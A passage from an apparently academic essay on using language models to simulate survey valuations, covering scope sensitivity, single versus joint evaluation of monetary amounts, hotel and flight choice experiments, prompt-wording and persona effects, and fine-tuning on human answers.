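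The author also tried a version in which each employee could not work at all. This made each employee's loss about five times as large, but the answers were almost identical. Dropping the request for a "gut" reaction changed the numbers but not the pattern. Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't help either, and the reasoning was often flawed.

When the author asked all the questions in one chat, from the smallest percentage upwards, the suggested budget kept rising with the size of the problem. The author thought this was probably because the model was keeping its answers consistent. These were quick tests, and the settings may have differed because the author typed the single chat into a browser but ran the others through a spreadsheet tool. A much larger experiment has since found the same pattern in newer models, though it tested feelings about money instead of budgets.

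### Forty wins and losses, shown in three ways

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how they would feel about winning and about losing each of 20 amounts between £0.20 and £12. For wins, the prompt described a game in which the player picks one of two shapes and has a 50 per cent chance of winning the stated amount, otherwise getting nothing. The model rated how it would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy).

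The ratings are not willingness to pay. Nobody gives anything up, there is no public good, and the scale has a top. The experiment is useful here because it varies how many amounts the model can see while keeping the amounts the same. It had three conditions:

- In single evaluation, each amount had its own prompt and the model saw no others.
- In the memory condition, the amounts still came one at a time, but each prompt began with a record of the model's earlier questions and answers.
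- In joint evaluation, one prompt listed all 40 outcomes and the model returned a numbered list of ratings.

Marks and Vollberg simulated 30 participants per model and condition, without personas. Each participant was a separate series of prompts to the same model, in its own random order, so in single evaluation the 30 participants amount to extra samples from that model. Of the ten models, nine were instruction-tuned and one was a base model that the team had tested earlier. They tested only two of the instruction-tuned models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in all three conditions.

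### What the exponent measures

To summarise the ratings, Marks and Vollberg fitted a power function,

rating = βx^ρ,

where x is the amount in pounds. β is the rating for £1, and ρ sets how fast ratings grow from there. If ρ is 1, a sum twice as large gets a rating twice as high. If ρ is close to 0, every sum gets nearly the same rating. Doubling the amount multiplies the rating by 2^ρ:

ρ = 0.16: 2^0.16 ≈ 1.12

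ρ = 0.98: 2^0.98 ≈ 1.97

The exponent ρ is also an elasticity, because a one per cent rise in the amount raises the rating by about ρ per cent. But the WTP thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 don't apply to it, because they concern what people would pay, while the ratings measure how happy people say they would be.

All nine instruction-tuned models had exponents far below 1 when they rated amounts one at a time. The last two columns of this table come from putting £0.20 and £12 into the fitted curves for wins.

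| Model (single evaluation) | ρ, wins | ρ, losses | Fitted rating for winning £0.20 | Fitted rating for winning £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 9 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15 | 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 17 | 43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 21 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 30 | 55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 23 | 37 |
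| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 24 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 46 | 52 |

GPT-4o mini shows an extreme ceiling effect. It rates winning 20 pence at about 46 out of 50, which leaves almost no room to rate £12 higher. (Values above 50 mean that the fitted curve overshoots the top of the scale.) The models that gave $5 to every named child had a similar problem. But the ceiling can't fully explain the low exponents, because GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 also have them and rate £12 at only about 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates £12 only about three points above 20 pence, even though it has the most room above its £12 rating.

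Low exponents in single evaluation aren't necessarily a mistake. A model shown only "£12" isn't told that this is the largest prize in the experiment. If it rated prizes proportionally and gave £1,000 a 50, £12 would score 0.6 and 20 pence would score 0.01. Fitting both small and life-changing sums on a scale that stops at 50 requires rating the larger ones closer together. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that they did not repeat the test on an unbounded scale, which would show how much the bounded scale contributes to the low exponents.

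The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, had an exponent of about 0.07, which suggests that instruction tuning isn't needed to produce flat ratings. Marks and Vollberg treat this as preliminary because the provider withdrew the model before the main experiment, so they had to use answers to an earlier prompt that did not state the 50 per cent chance of winning.

### Ratings straighten when other amounts are in view

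For the two models tested in all three conditions, the exponent rose each time the prompt gave more opportunity for comparison. Marks and Vollberg found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a story about share trading, in which the user of a trading app sees that a stock has moved by between 0.2 and 12 per cent and then discovers that they own it. Each cell gives the exponent for gains, then losses.

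| Model and task | Single | Memory | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, money | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.34 / 0.45 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, money | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, shares | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Kimi K2.5, shares | 0.30 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.98 |

In the money task, GPT-5 nano's fitted rating for a win less than doubles from £0.20 to £12 when the model rates one amount at a time. In joint evaluation, the rating grows about 55-fold for a sum 60 times larger. This difference is far too large to be noise, and it appeared even though the joint prompt included an instruction to treat each item as a separate, independent scenario.

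Joint evaluation changes both the amounts in view and the form of the answer, since the model writes one terse list instead of 40 separate replies. In the memory condition, the model still answers one question at a time but can see earlier amounts and ratings, so the rise in its exponent probably comes from seeing them rather than from the answer format.

Exponents in the memory condition varied widely between runs. Some of the 30 simulated participants gave ratings that rose in a nearly straight line, while others jumped almost at once to a high rating and stayed there, even though all 30 ran on the same model with the same instructions. This is probably because early answers shape later ones. A run that rates £2 at 40 has only ten points left for all larger amounts, whereas a run that rates £2 at 8 can go up in proportion. The average exponent of 0.56 for Kimi K2.5 therefore may not describe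 a typical run.

### The human figure to compare with

Marks and Vollberg note that the models' single-evaluation ratings are much flatter than the usual human exponent of 0.88 implies. But that exponent comes from people's choices between gambles, so it isn't a fair comparison for ratings of feelings.

The experiment that Marks and Vollberg adapted gives a better figure. In *Models of Affective Decision Making*, Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016) had people in London play the shape game for real money, with the same range of £0.20 to £12. In some blocks the players rated their expected feelings before picking a shape, and in others they rated their actual feelings after seeing the result. Across 56 people, the average exponent was 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for experienced ones, so doubling a prize multiplied the expected feeling by about 1.4.

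The models also rated feelings in advance, so 0.51 is the exponent to compare with theirs. The players worked through four blocks of at least 40 trials each and soon knew which sums were large for this game, so the memory condition is their closest match. In that condition, the models' exponents for money run from 0.34 to 0.56, so in this respect their ratings look quite human. The agreement is only rough, because Charpentier and colleagues fitted a curve to each person and averaged the exponents, while Marks and Vollberg fitted one curve to all of a model's ratings.

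Neither experiment includes comparable human data for single evaluation. Collecting it would require a large sample in which each person saw and rated only one amount. Until someone runs that study, we can't conclude from exponents of 0.16 or 0.20 that models are less sensitive to amounts than people are.

The models' ratings of losses resembled people's less closely. Charpentier and colleagues found that people rated equal gains and losses about equally strongly. In single evaluation, eight of the nine instruction-tuned models reacted more strongly to gains (judged by β, the rating for £1). Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at the top of the scale and large losses at only about half that strength. This asymmetry mostly disappeared when the models had to choose between gambles, so it is weak evidence that they would vote for expensive river clean-ups.

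### Flat ratings and sharp choices

In a separate task, the models chose between a 50% chance of winning a sum and a smaller certain sum, or between taking and refusing a bet with equal chances of a gain and a loss. These choices show that a model whose ratings barely change with the amount can still respond strongly to amounts when choosing.

GPT-5 nano's single-evaluation curve gives £12 a rating of about 40, so an even chance of £12 is worth about 20 on this scale. A certain 20 pence gets about 21. If the model chose by these ratings, it would take the 20 pence. But GPT-5 nano took the gamble 99.9 per cent of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value (the average payout over many plays), and 0.2 per cent of the time when it had the lower.

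A choice puts two outcomes side by side, so it is a small joint evaluation. As Marks and Vollberg point out, this mostly explains why a model's ratings can barely change with the amount while its choices depend on it strongly. The difference doesn't show that the model has one set of values for feeling and another for acting. Similar answers to different amounts in single evaluation are therefore poor evidence that a model can't tell the amounts apart.

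Including a model's earlier answers in the prompt can improve one kind of answer while making another noisier. Kimi K2.5's ratings became much more proportional with this history, but its choices about gambles followed expected value less closely. With single prompts, it took 94 per cent of the gambles with the higher expected value and 10 per cent of those with the lower. With the history, it took 74 and 26 per cent.

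### The parallel with scope tests

Single evaluation corresponds to an external scope test and joint evaluation to an internal one. People also do better on internal tests, and this difference was part of the dispute over contingent valuation from the start. As Carson recounts, Daniel Kahneman reported that people would pay little more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than only those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Kahneman argued that economists had missed this because, in their experiments, the same people had valued every amount.

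Anyone simulating a survey should therefore present the amounts to the model as the original respondents saw them. The Atlanta shoppers never learned that other versions of their questionnaire gave different numbers of birds. A prompt that lists all three numbers imitates a different survey, so if the model's answers rise more steeply than the shoppers' did, that is little evidence of how models differ from people. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and separate amounts that respondents saw together. Chung's Amazon experiment was an internal test, in which each respondent valued both programmes, so a researcher who wants to reproduce it should keep both in the same conversation.

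The answer format can matter as much as the number of amounts in view. Bateman and Brouwer, in *Consistency and construction in stated WTP for health risk reductions*, asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk of skin cancer for themselves or for their household. Answers failed the scope test when people named their own figure but passed when they said yes or no to a stated price. In Alexander and Kling's river study, the same models also gave very different values in response to the open-ended question and the referendum. So if one simulation uses separate yes-or-no votes and another uses a list of open-ended amounts, a difference in their scope elasticities could come from the answer format or from the number of amounts in view.

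Amounts of money are unusually easy to compare. £12 is 12 times £1, and a model shown both amounts can use that ratio without considering what either is for. There is no equally obvious ratio between the values of 2,000 and 200,000 birds, or of one clean lake and ten. I expect joint evaluation to make WTP for public goods rise more steeply with scope too, but the jump from 0.16 to 0.98 is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

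### Valuing the amounts or copying them

A model can produce nearly proportional ratings by simple methods that don't involve valuing anything, so such ratings aren't necessarily a success. In the money task, GPT-5 nano gave the amount as the rating in 25 of its 30 joint runs. It rated winning £12 as 12 and losing £12 as −12, and it rounded amounts in pence to whole numbers. It did the same in 13 of the 30 runs in the share task.

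Kimi K2.5 seems to have used a different shortcut. Its joint curve for wins has β = 4.6 and ρ = 0.96, and

4.6 × 12^0.96 ≈ 50,

which is exactly the top of the scale. The curve for losses reaches about 51 at £12, and the curve for rising shares reaches about 50 at 12 per cent. Kimi K2.5 apparently matched the largest item on the list to the largest rating and spread the rest out evenly below it. Marks and Vollberg mention a theory from the 1960s that describes people doing something similar when they judge a set of items together.

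If this is right, the ratings depend on the other amounts in the list at least as much as on the amount being rated. Adding a prize of £1,200 should lower the rating for £12 from about 50 to about 0.5. GPT-5 nano's ratings would stay the same until the amounts passed 50, the top of the scale. Both predictions would be easy to check, but neither result would mean that the value the model assigns to £12 had changed.

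The format also changed the level of the ratings. GPT-5 nano's fitted rating for winning £1 was about 27 in single evaluation and 1.6 in joint evaluation. For £12, it fell from about 40 to 18. In a valuation survey, such a shift would be as serious as a change in elasticity, because a government considering a clean-up needs to know whether households would pay $27 or $1.60, as well as whether they would pay more for a larger clean-up.

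A model's answers can be consistent within a conversation and still start from an arbitrary amount. Suppose a model says in one conversation that it would pay $5 to save 2,000 birds, $10 for 4,000 and $20 for 8,000. In another, it says $50, $100 and $200 for the same numbers of birds. Both sets of answers have an elasticity of one, but the amounts differ tenfold. Researchers can detect this by presenting the same numbers of birds in several orders and comparing the first answers with the later ones. Only the first answer in each conversation is unaffected by other answers, so the first answers together form an external scope test.

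*The scope test revisited* (2006) also gives a theoretical reason to be careful, finding that sensitivity to scope is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person's answers to rest on consistent preferences. Well-behaved preferences under which more is always better produce a response to scope, but a respondent can respond to scope without having such preferences. For example, a model might do so by copying the numbers from the prompt.

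Joint evaluation can still be useful. Answers that depart from proportion for a reason in the scenario would be better evidence of valuation, because they would at least show that the model was using more than the numbers. People's answers departed in this way when they valued the last rise in Mono Lake less because of its rock towers.

### Asking for several answers at once

Joint evaluation might suggest that asking for more answers in the same reply generally reduces bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a related idea. The model gave five estimates of a single quantity, each with a weight, instead of judging several amounts, and a program averaged the estimates. The questions concerned facts and probabilities, not prices.

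Asking models for several estimates helped in some cases and hurt in others. One experiment showed models an irrelevant number before they estimated a quantity and measured how far their estimates followed it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Asking for five estimates cut this effect from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. In another experiment, the prompt revealed how a situation had turned out and then asked how likely that outcome was. Asking for five estimates raised gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. In a later test on other questions, just asking for a weight beside each estimate increased the error in probability calculations by 2.75 points.

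One of Jhang's experiments is closer to single and joint evaluation. Jhang described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely it is that this person drives a long-haul truck, belongs to a birdwatching club, does both, or does at least one. Doing both can't be more likely than driving the truck, but people often judge such combinations to be more likely. Jhang asked for the four probabilities either in separate conversations or all together, and calculated how far the probability of doing both exceeded that of driving the truck.

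Asking for all four together lowered this figure by between 2.3 and 3.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The change was in the direction logic favours, as in the money ratings, but every estimate was below the five points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference that mattered. For Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini, the average already had the correct sign when the model answered each question separately, so there was no average error to correct. Separate questions can still produce errors on particular items, and Jhang's averages do not show how often.

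Jhang's result doesn't contradict Marks and Vollberg's, because the treatments differ. Marks and Vollberg's list of 40 outcomes lets the model compare different amounts, while Jhang's five estimates are all guesses at the same amount, written in one reply and influenced by the ones before. Researchers therefore have little reason to expect that asking for five prices for the same programme will fix flat WTP.

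### Choosing between numbers of lives

In the simplest comparison, a model is shown two outcomes and asked which it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models, using outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness. From thousands of choices, they estimated a utility score for each outcome. The larger the gap between two outcomes' scores, the more reliably the model should pick the one with the higher score.

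Within any one religion, country or species, the rank correlation between the number saved and these scores averaged 0.9998, where 1 means that saving more always scored higher. So when both numbers are visible, the models very rarely choose to save fewer of the same group.

But a rank correlation ignores the size of each step. It would be perfect if saving 1, 2 and 60 pandas scored 1, 2 and 60, or if they scored 1, 1.01 and 1.02. For Qwen3.6 Plus, for example, the fitted scores were −2.49 for saving one cockroach, −2.13 for two and −1.94 for 60. The second cockroach raised the score by 0.36, and the next 58 together raised it by only 0.19, so the scores did not rise in proportion to the number saved. We can't calculate an elasticity because the scale has no natural zero, and the scores also depend on which other outcomes were in the set. A version of the bird survey in this format could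 show that a model prefers saving 200,000 birds to saving 2,000, which is the minimum a scope test requires, but not how much more it would pay to save the larger number.

Pricing the difference would require one of the options to cost something. Zhou and Ackerman instead tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it works. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Other models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each text was written for. Texts written for an outcome the model preferred won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after a plain instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8 per cent.

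The preferred and less preferred outcomes often differed in who would be saved as well as how many, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of numbers. Still, the models did not write better texts when they could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. WTP surveys are based on the assumption that people who say 1,000 lives matter more than one will give up more to save them. The models' ranking of outcomes did not lead to extra effort, which was the experiment's closest equivalent to payment.

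## How wording and personas move the price when the good stays the same

In a scope test, the researcher attributes any difference in price between two texts to the amount of the good. This is safe only if the model's price stays the same when the text changes in ways unrelated to quantity. Often the price changes anyway. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued cleaner rivers far more highly when it reasoned before answering. The clearest evidence on the effect of descriptions comes from hotel rooms, an ordinary market good.

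### From hotel choices to a price

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between hotel rooms for a user who leaves all decisions to the model. They copied the room features from a 2015 survey in which Masiero, Heo and Pan estimated what people would pay for rooms in a mid-sized Hong Kong hotel. Each room had a city or harbour view, was on a higher or lower floor, and could come with access to the hotel club, alcohol in the free minibar, a guest smartphone and a refundable booking. Prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (HK$100 is about US$13). These features allow 480 different rooms, which Reusens and colleagues paired at random into 240 choices.

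No question asks for a price, so the price has to come from the pattern of choices. The first step is to give each room a score that adds up its features and its cost:

score = α + β_view × view + β_club × club + … + β_price × price.

The α term absorbs any leaning towards the option in a particular position. A logit formula then turns the two scores into a probability:

Pr(choose A) = exp(score A) / [exp(score A) + exp(score B)].

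Software finds the β values that make the model's 240 choices most likely. WTP for club access is the price increase that cancels the points club access adds, which is β_club divided by β_price with the minus sign dropped.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fitted values are 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price. Reusens and colleagues had divided each feature by its standard deviation before fitting, so we have to undo that. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature and about HK$566 for the price:

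Points added by club access: 9.94 / 0.5 = 19.88

Points lost per extra HK$1: 13.25 / 566 = 0.0234

WTP: 19.88 / 0.0234 ≈ HK$850.

| WTP per night (HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Alcohol in minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
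| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models give higher values than people do for the club and the refundable booking, and a lower value for the view. But some of these figures depend heavily on the order of the options. When Reusens and colleagues swapped options A and B and changed nothing else, GPT-4o's price for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 and Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193. Gemini's fell only from HK$264 to HK$241.

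### The same harbour in more words

The original prompt mentioned the harbour view in a single phrase. A longer version added that famous people keep beautiful boats there and that the user can see far across the water to the most beautiful sunsets. Averaged over both orders of the options, WTP for the view nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama.

The averages had been about HK$250 for Gemini, HK$240 for GPT-4o and HK$350 for Llama. The longer text, two sentences of hotel copy, therefore raised them to roughly HK$500 for Gemini, above HK$950 for GPT-4o and above HK$1,400 for Llama. For GPT-4o and Llama, the average for a harbour view rose from less than half of what people would pay to more than people would pay.

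By contrast, the value of club access fell by about half for all three models when the prompt no longer explained that the club offered extras such as breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Llama's estimate dropped from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

The two versions also differ in content, so this is not purely an effect of length. Breakfast is part of what a guest gets from the club, so someone who doesn't know about it has a good reason to pay less. The sunsets are also useful information, though the famous boat owners are mostly flattery. Nobody tested the two versions on people, who might respond in the same way, since hotels presumably write such copy because it works on guests.

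Even so, the changes are large by the standards of scope tests. WTP from two of these models rose more than fourfold for the same harbour, whereas in the Norwegian oil-spill survey it rose 1.7-fold when the soiled coastline became 80 times longer.

Rewording that kept the content mattered less, at least for the strongest model. Across three paraphrases, Gemini's prices stayed fairly stable, GPT-4o's varied more, and the most variable were Llama's, some of which were negative. Quoting prices in US dollars or raising the temperature usually made little difference.

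### Travellers who always pay more

Reusens and colleagues also told the models who the user was. One persona was a student who wanted to travel the world as cheaply as possible. The other was a business traveler whose employer was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible.

| WTP for club access (HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
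| Student (people: leisure travellers) | −190 | 160 | no estimate | 411 |
| No persona (people: everyone) | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Business traveller | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 |

Business travellers in the human survey would pay 25 per cent more for the club than leisure travellers. GPT-4o's business persona would pay about 80 times as much as its student persona. Gemini's student persona picked the cheaper room every time, so its choices give no estimate of what it would pay for the club.

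HK$92,562 is not a believable price for breakfast and cocktails. The rooms Gemini chose between never differed by more than HK$1,600, so the figure extrapolates far beyond those choices. It is so high because the employer is paying, which leaves β_price close to zero. Gemini followed its instructions sensibly, but the personas state a rule for spending money and so leave out the differences among real students and among real business travellers.

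Past choices had a similar influence. When the prompt showed three invented past bookings, all of the more expensive room, the value of club access rose 6.4-fold for Llama, 8.5-fold for GPT-4o and 10-fold for Gemini. Three bookings of the cheaper room usually lowered values, but they raised the value of the view. A single booking of the cheaper room had a less predictable effect, and it raised nearly all of GPT-4o's values.

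Combining the two kinds of information helped in one case. With the student persona and three cheap bookings, Llama no longer gave negative prices, and its WTP for the refundable booking was HK$164, compared with HK$115 for leisure travellers. But with the business persona and three expensive bookings, Gemini's choices began to favour higher prices as such, which makes WTP meaningless.

Real past choices may be more useful than invented ones. In *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025) simulated 561 people who had taken a British survey about home heating. Including a person's earlier choices in the prompt helped most, while longer prompts with more facts about the person tended to lower accuracy. But they measured accuracy as how often a model predicted the right option, and a model can do that fairly well while getting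 WTP wrong.

### Invisible characters and the value of an hour

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024, since updated with newer models) examined much smaller changes to the prompt. In its main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and Flight B costs $350 and takes two. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose Flight A from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding five blank lines lowered that probability for Google's Gemma 4 12B from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi read these probabilities directly from the models, so the changes are not due to random sampling.

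When several details change at once, their effects can depend on one another. Mohammadi uses Shapley values to divide the combined effect among the changes. Each change's share is the average amount the result moves when that change is added, across every possible order of adding the changes one at a time.

Raising Flight A's price by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 under the original wording. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's.) After ten small edits to wording and formatting, the same price rise lowered them by only 2.50. If we treat the ten edits as one block, the price rise can come either before or after them, and its Shapley value is the average of its effects in those two orders, −2.875.

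Mohammadi calculated each edit's share of the credit across 16 versions of the flight question. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the ten edits together received more credit than the $150 price change in half the versions. For the two Gemma models, the price change outweighed the edits more often.

The implied value of travel time is surprisingly steady given how far the choices moved. Mohammadi estimated it by fitting the log-odds to the differences in price and travel time, then dividing one coefficient by the other, as in the hotel study. The formats in the table are the 64 combinations of six formatting changes.

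| Value of an hour saved | Original format | Range over 64 formats | With price-conscious persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $50.94 | $48.50 to $54.80 | $25.33 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $50.83 | $45.97 to $55.19 | $24.83 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $54.59 | $52.33 to $59.85 | $30.84 |
| Muse Glimmer | $60.85 | $54.88 to $85.52 | $46.45 |

The two-sentence price-conscious persona, which describes a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices before buying, halved the value of an hour for both Gemma models. For Gemma 4 31B, no combination of formats came close to halving it. Even the persona "You are a consumer" raised that model's value of an hour to $59.40.

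WTP stays steady partly because it is a ratio here. If a format makes the model favour option A, the α term captures that preference. If it makes the model respond less to price and to time by the same proportion, the two reductions cancel. Adding "You are a consumer" to the prompt lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, but its value of an hour rose only from $50.83 to $52.42.

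A referendum question is much less protected from changes in wording or persona. Its WTP is α/β, where α is the general leaning towards yes, so anything that pushes the model towards yes directly raises the price. In the earlier example, α = 3 and β = 0.002 give a WTP of $1,500. An edit that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a yes raises it to 3.5/0.002 = $1,750. A shift of 0.5 is realistic, because replacing "Flight" with "Option" moved Muse Glimmer that far between its two flights.

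In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) simulated laptop shoppers. When asked "Which laptop, if any, did you purchase?", the model almost never declined to buy. When asked whether it had purchased a laptop and, if so, which one, it declined far more often. Among the simulated shoppers who did buy, the two questions gave similar market shares. The wording therefore mainly changed whether the model bought anything, which is the same kind of yes-or-no choice that a referendum on a public good measures.

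### Is $50 an hour the model's price or the survey's?

Mohammadi's prices may be steady because the model ignores the actual figures. The flights always cost $200 or $350 and take two or five hours, so the differences are $150 and three hours. A model that gives "cheaper" and "faster" equal weight, regardless of the amounts, will produce a price of $150/3 = $50 an hour.

Mohammadi also tested hotels, where the same rule would give $15 for each mile closer to the centre, and phones, where it would give $0.78 per gigabyte of storage. In the original format, all 12 values (four models, three products) are within about 25% of the rule's predictions. The price-conscious persona shows that the design doesn't force this result, but the design can't exclude the rule. Only two of the 16 flight questions involve a real trade-off, and the rest are ties or have one flight that is plainly better. Changing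 the price gap to $60 would be a simple check, since a real value of time should stay near $50 while the rule would give $20.

In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) asked GPT-4o to rank 13 driving options that differed in toll, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. They kept the travel times fixed and changed the tolls to create six versions, in which the average cost of saving an hour ranged from $6.60 to $48.50. They combined these versions with four trip purposes, four hourly wages, and the driver's sex, age and education, and collected 60 answers for each of the 768 combinations.

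GPT-4o's average value of time was similar to people's, and it responded to the tolls on offer, as people do. People's estimated value of time rises when a survey offers more expensive ways to save time, so what they will pay depends partly on the questionnaire. But GPT-4o adjusted less than people do to the circumstances of the trip, and the gap was widest for income.

Alexander and Kling found the reverse for river clean-ups, where Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra responded to income far more strongly than people did. The goods, models and question formats all differ, so it's hard to say which of these differences matters. A researcher can't assume that income in a persona will have roughly the effect it has in people, or even know in advance whether the effect will be too strong or too weak.

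### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired answers. Brand and colleagues surveyed about 300 Americans for each of five studies of toothpaste, laptops and tablets, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the answers to one study and tested it on another. The model is now old, so their exact prices are mostly of historical interest.

Fine-tuning corrected several large errors. Before it, the model's answers implied a willingness to pay $8.20 or more for fluoride in toothpaste, while people would pay under $3. Its answers also favoured pancake and cucumber toothpaste, which people did not like. Training on answers about ordinary flavours brought the estimate for fluoride close to people's and made the model's answers unfavourable to both new flavours, although the training data included neither. The model still underestimated how much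 people disliked pancake (−$2.40 against about −$7.00).

Without fine-tuning, the model valued an invented feature, a projector built into a laptop, at about $1,074, nearly three times the human figure. Fine-tuning it on answers about ordinary laptops brought its estimate in line with the human figure. GPT-4o came close to that figure without fine-tuning, so a better model may sometimes make fine-tuning unnecessary.

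The corrections from fine-tuning on laptop answers did not extend to tablets. The model's prices for a tablet's brand, storage and memory moved further from people's, and its price for a larger screen went from positive to negative. The model's price for a larger laptop screen also stayed negative after fine-tuning, even though the training answers covered screen size.

The model also failed to reproduce differences between groups of people. Women in the survey would pay $249 more for a MacBook than for a rival laptop, while men would pay $50 less. After fine-tuning on answers labelled with gender and income, the model put the premium at $57 for women and $45 for men. Without fine-tuning, it had exaggerated some differences. It declined to buy 95 per cent of the time as a low-income shopper and 34 per cent as a high-income one, whereas people in both groups declined about half the time.

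This suggests that, in a scope test, training a model on people's valuations of one lake might improve its price for that lake without making its response to ten lakes more like people's. No one seems to have tested this. The toothpaste results suggest that the training may carry over to small extensions of a familiar good, but the tablet results suggest that it may not carry over to larger ones.

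In a simpler version of their toothpaste study, Brand and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's willingness to pay for fluoride was between $4.42 and $4.95. When they added flavours to the descriptions and allowed more combinations of brands, its willingness to pay for the same fluoride nearly doubled, while people's hardly differed between the two designs.

### A twofold rise from words alone

Suppose a model pays no attention to how many lakes a programme cleans, but doubles its price when the description is longer:

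| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| One lake | $50 | $100 |
| Ten lakes | $50 | $100 |

A researcher who describes one lake briefly and ten lakes at length, as most people would, sees the price rise from $50 to $100. The apparent elasticity is ln(2)/ln(10) ≈ 0.30, which passes the 0.2 threshold. Comparing prices within either column shows that the true elasticity is zero.

In general, if the wording alone multiplies the price by w,

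measured elasticity = true elasticity + ln(w) / ln(ratio of the amounts).

The last term is the error, and it shrinks as the amounts get further apart:

| Wording alone multiplies the price by | Good doubles | Good grows tenfold | Good grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If the good doubles in size and a change in wording alone doubles the stated price, the result looks like a proportional response to scope. Wording can also hide a real response if the larger good has the duller description.

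Mohammadi's figures give an idea of how large the error from formatting might be. Muse Glimmer's highest price across the 64 formats is 1.56 times its lowest. If the smaller good were priced in the lowest-priced format and a good ten times larger in the highest-priced one, formatting would add 0.19 to Muse Glimmer's elasticity and 0.05 to Gemma 4 31B's. These are worst cases, and they assume that the price of a public good would vary as much with formatting as the price of travel time.

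### Keeping the words still

The simplest remedy is to change only the number in the prompt, such as from 2,000 birds to 200,000, so that little else can explain a difference in the answers. Researchers should also keep the percentages from the original bird questionnaires if they want to know whether a model imitates the Atlanta shoppers, but a test of coherence is better without them.

Embedding tests are harder to control, because a package of services takes more words to describe than one of its parts. Researchers can list every service in every version and mark each as funded or not funded, so that all the descriptions have about the same length and content. This would also meet Carson's objection to the short list in the Vancouver survey. Where descriptions have to differ, researchers can write a short and a long version for each amount and test all four combinations, as in the table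 of lakes.

Testing an effect with one careful wording isn't enough, because another wording can reverse it. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the $200 fare in 1,024 versions of the flight question that all meant the same thing. This made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and it made no difference in the other 248.

So a scope test needs several paraphrases, each used with every amount of the good. The researcher can then calculate an elasticity within each paraphrase, where the wording is constant and can't create a difference by itself, and report the spread. An elasticity of 0.3 in one wording and zero in four others is stronger evidence of an effect of that wording than of sensitivity to the number of birds. Mohammadi recommends choosing the edits before seeing any answers, because afterwards it is easy to keep the version that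 gives the hoped-for result. The researcher should also plan to reverse the order of the answer options, since doing so changed GPT-4o's answers about the harbour view.

The set of personas also needs to be identical for every amount of the good. If a price-conscious persona halves all the prices, say from $40 and $80 to $20 and $40, the elasticity stays the same, but any estimate of the programme's total value is also halved. A persona that fixes the answer is a bigger problem. Gemini, given a student persona, always chose the cheapest room, and a simulated taxpayer with the same instructions would probably reject every programme at any cost, whether it saved one lake or ten.

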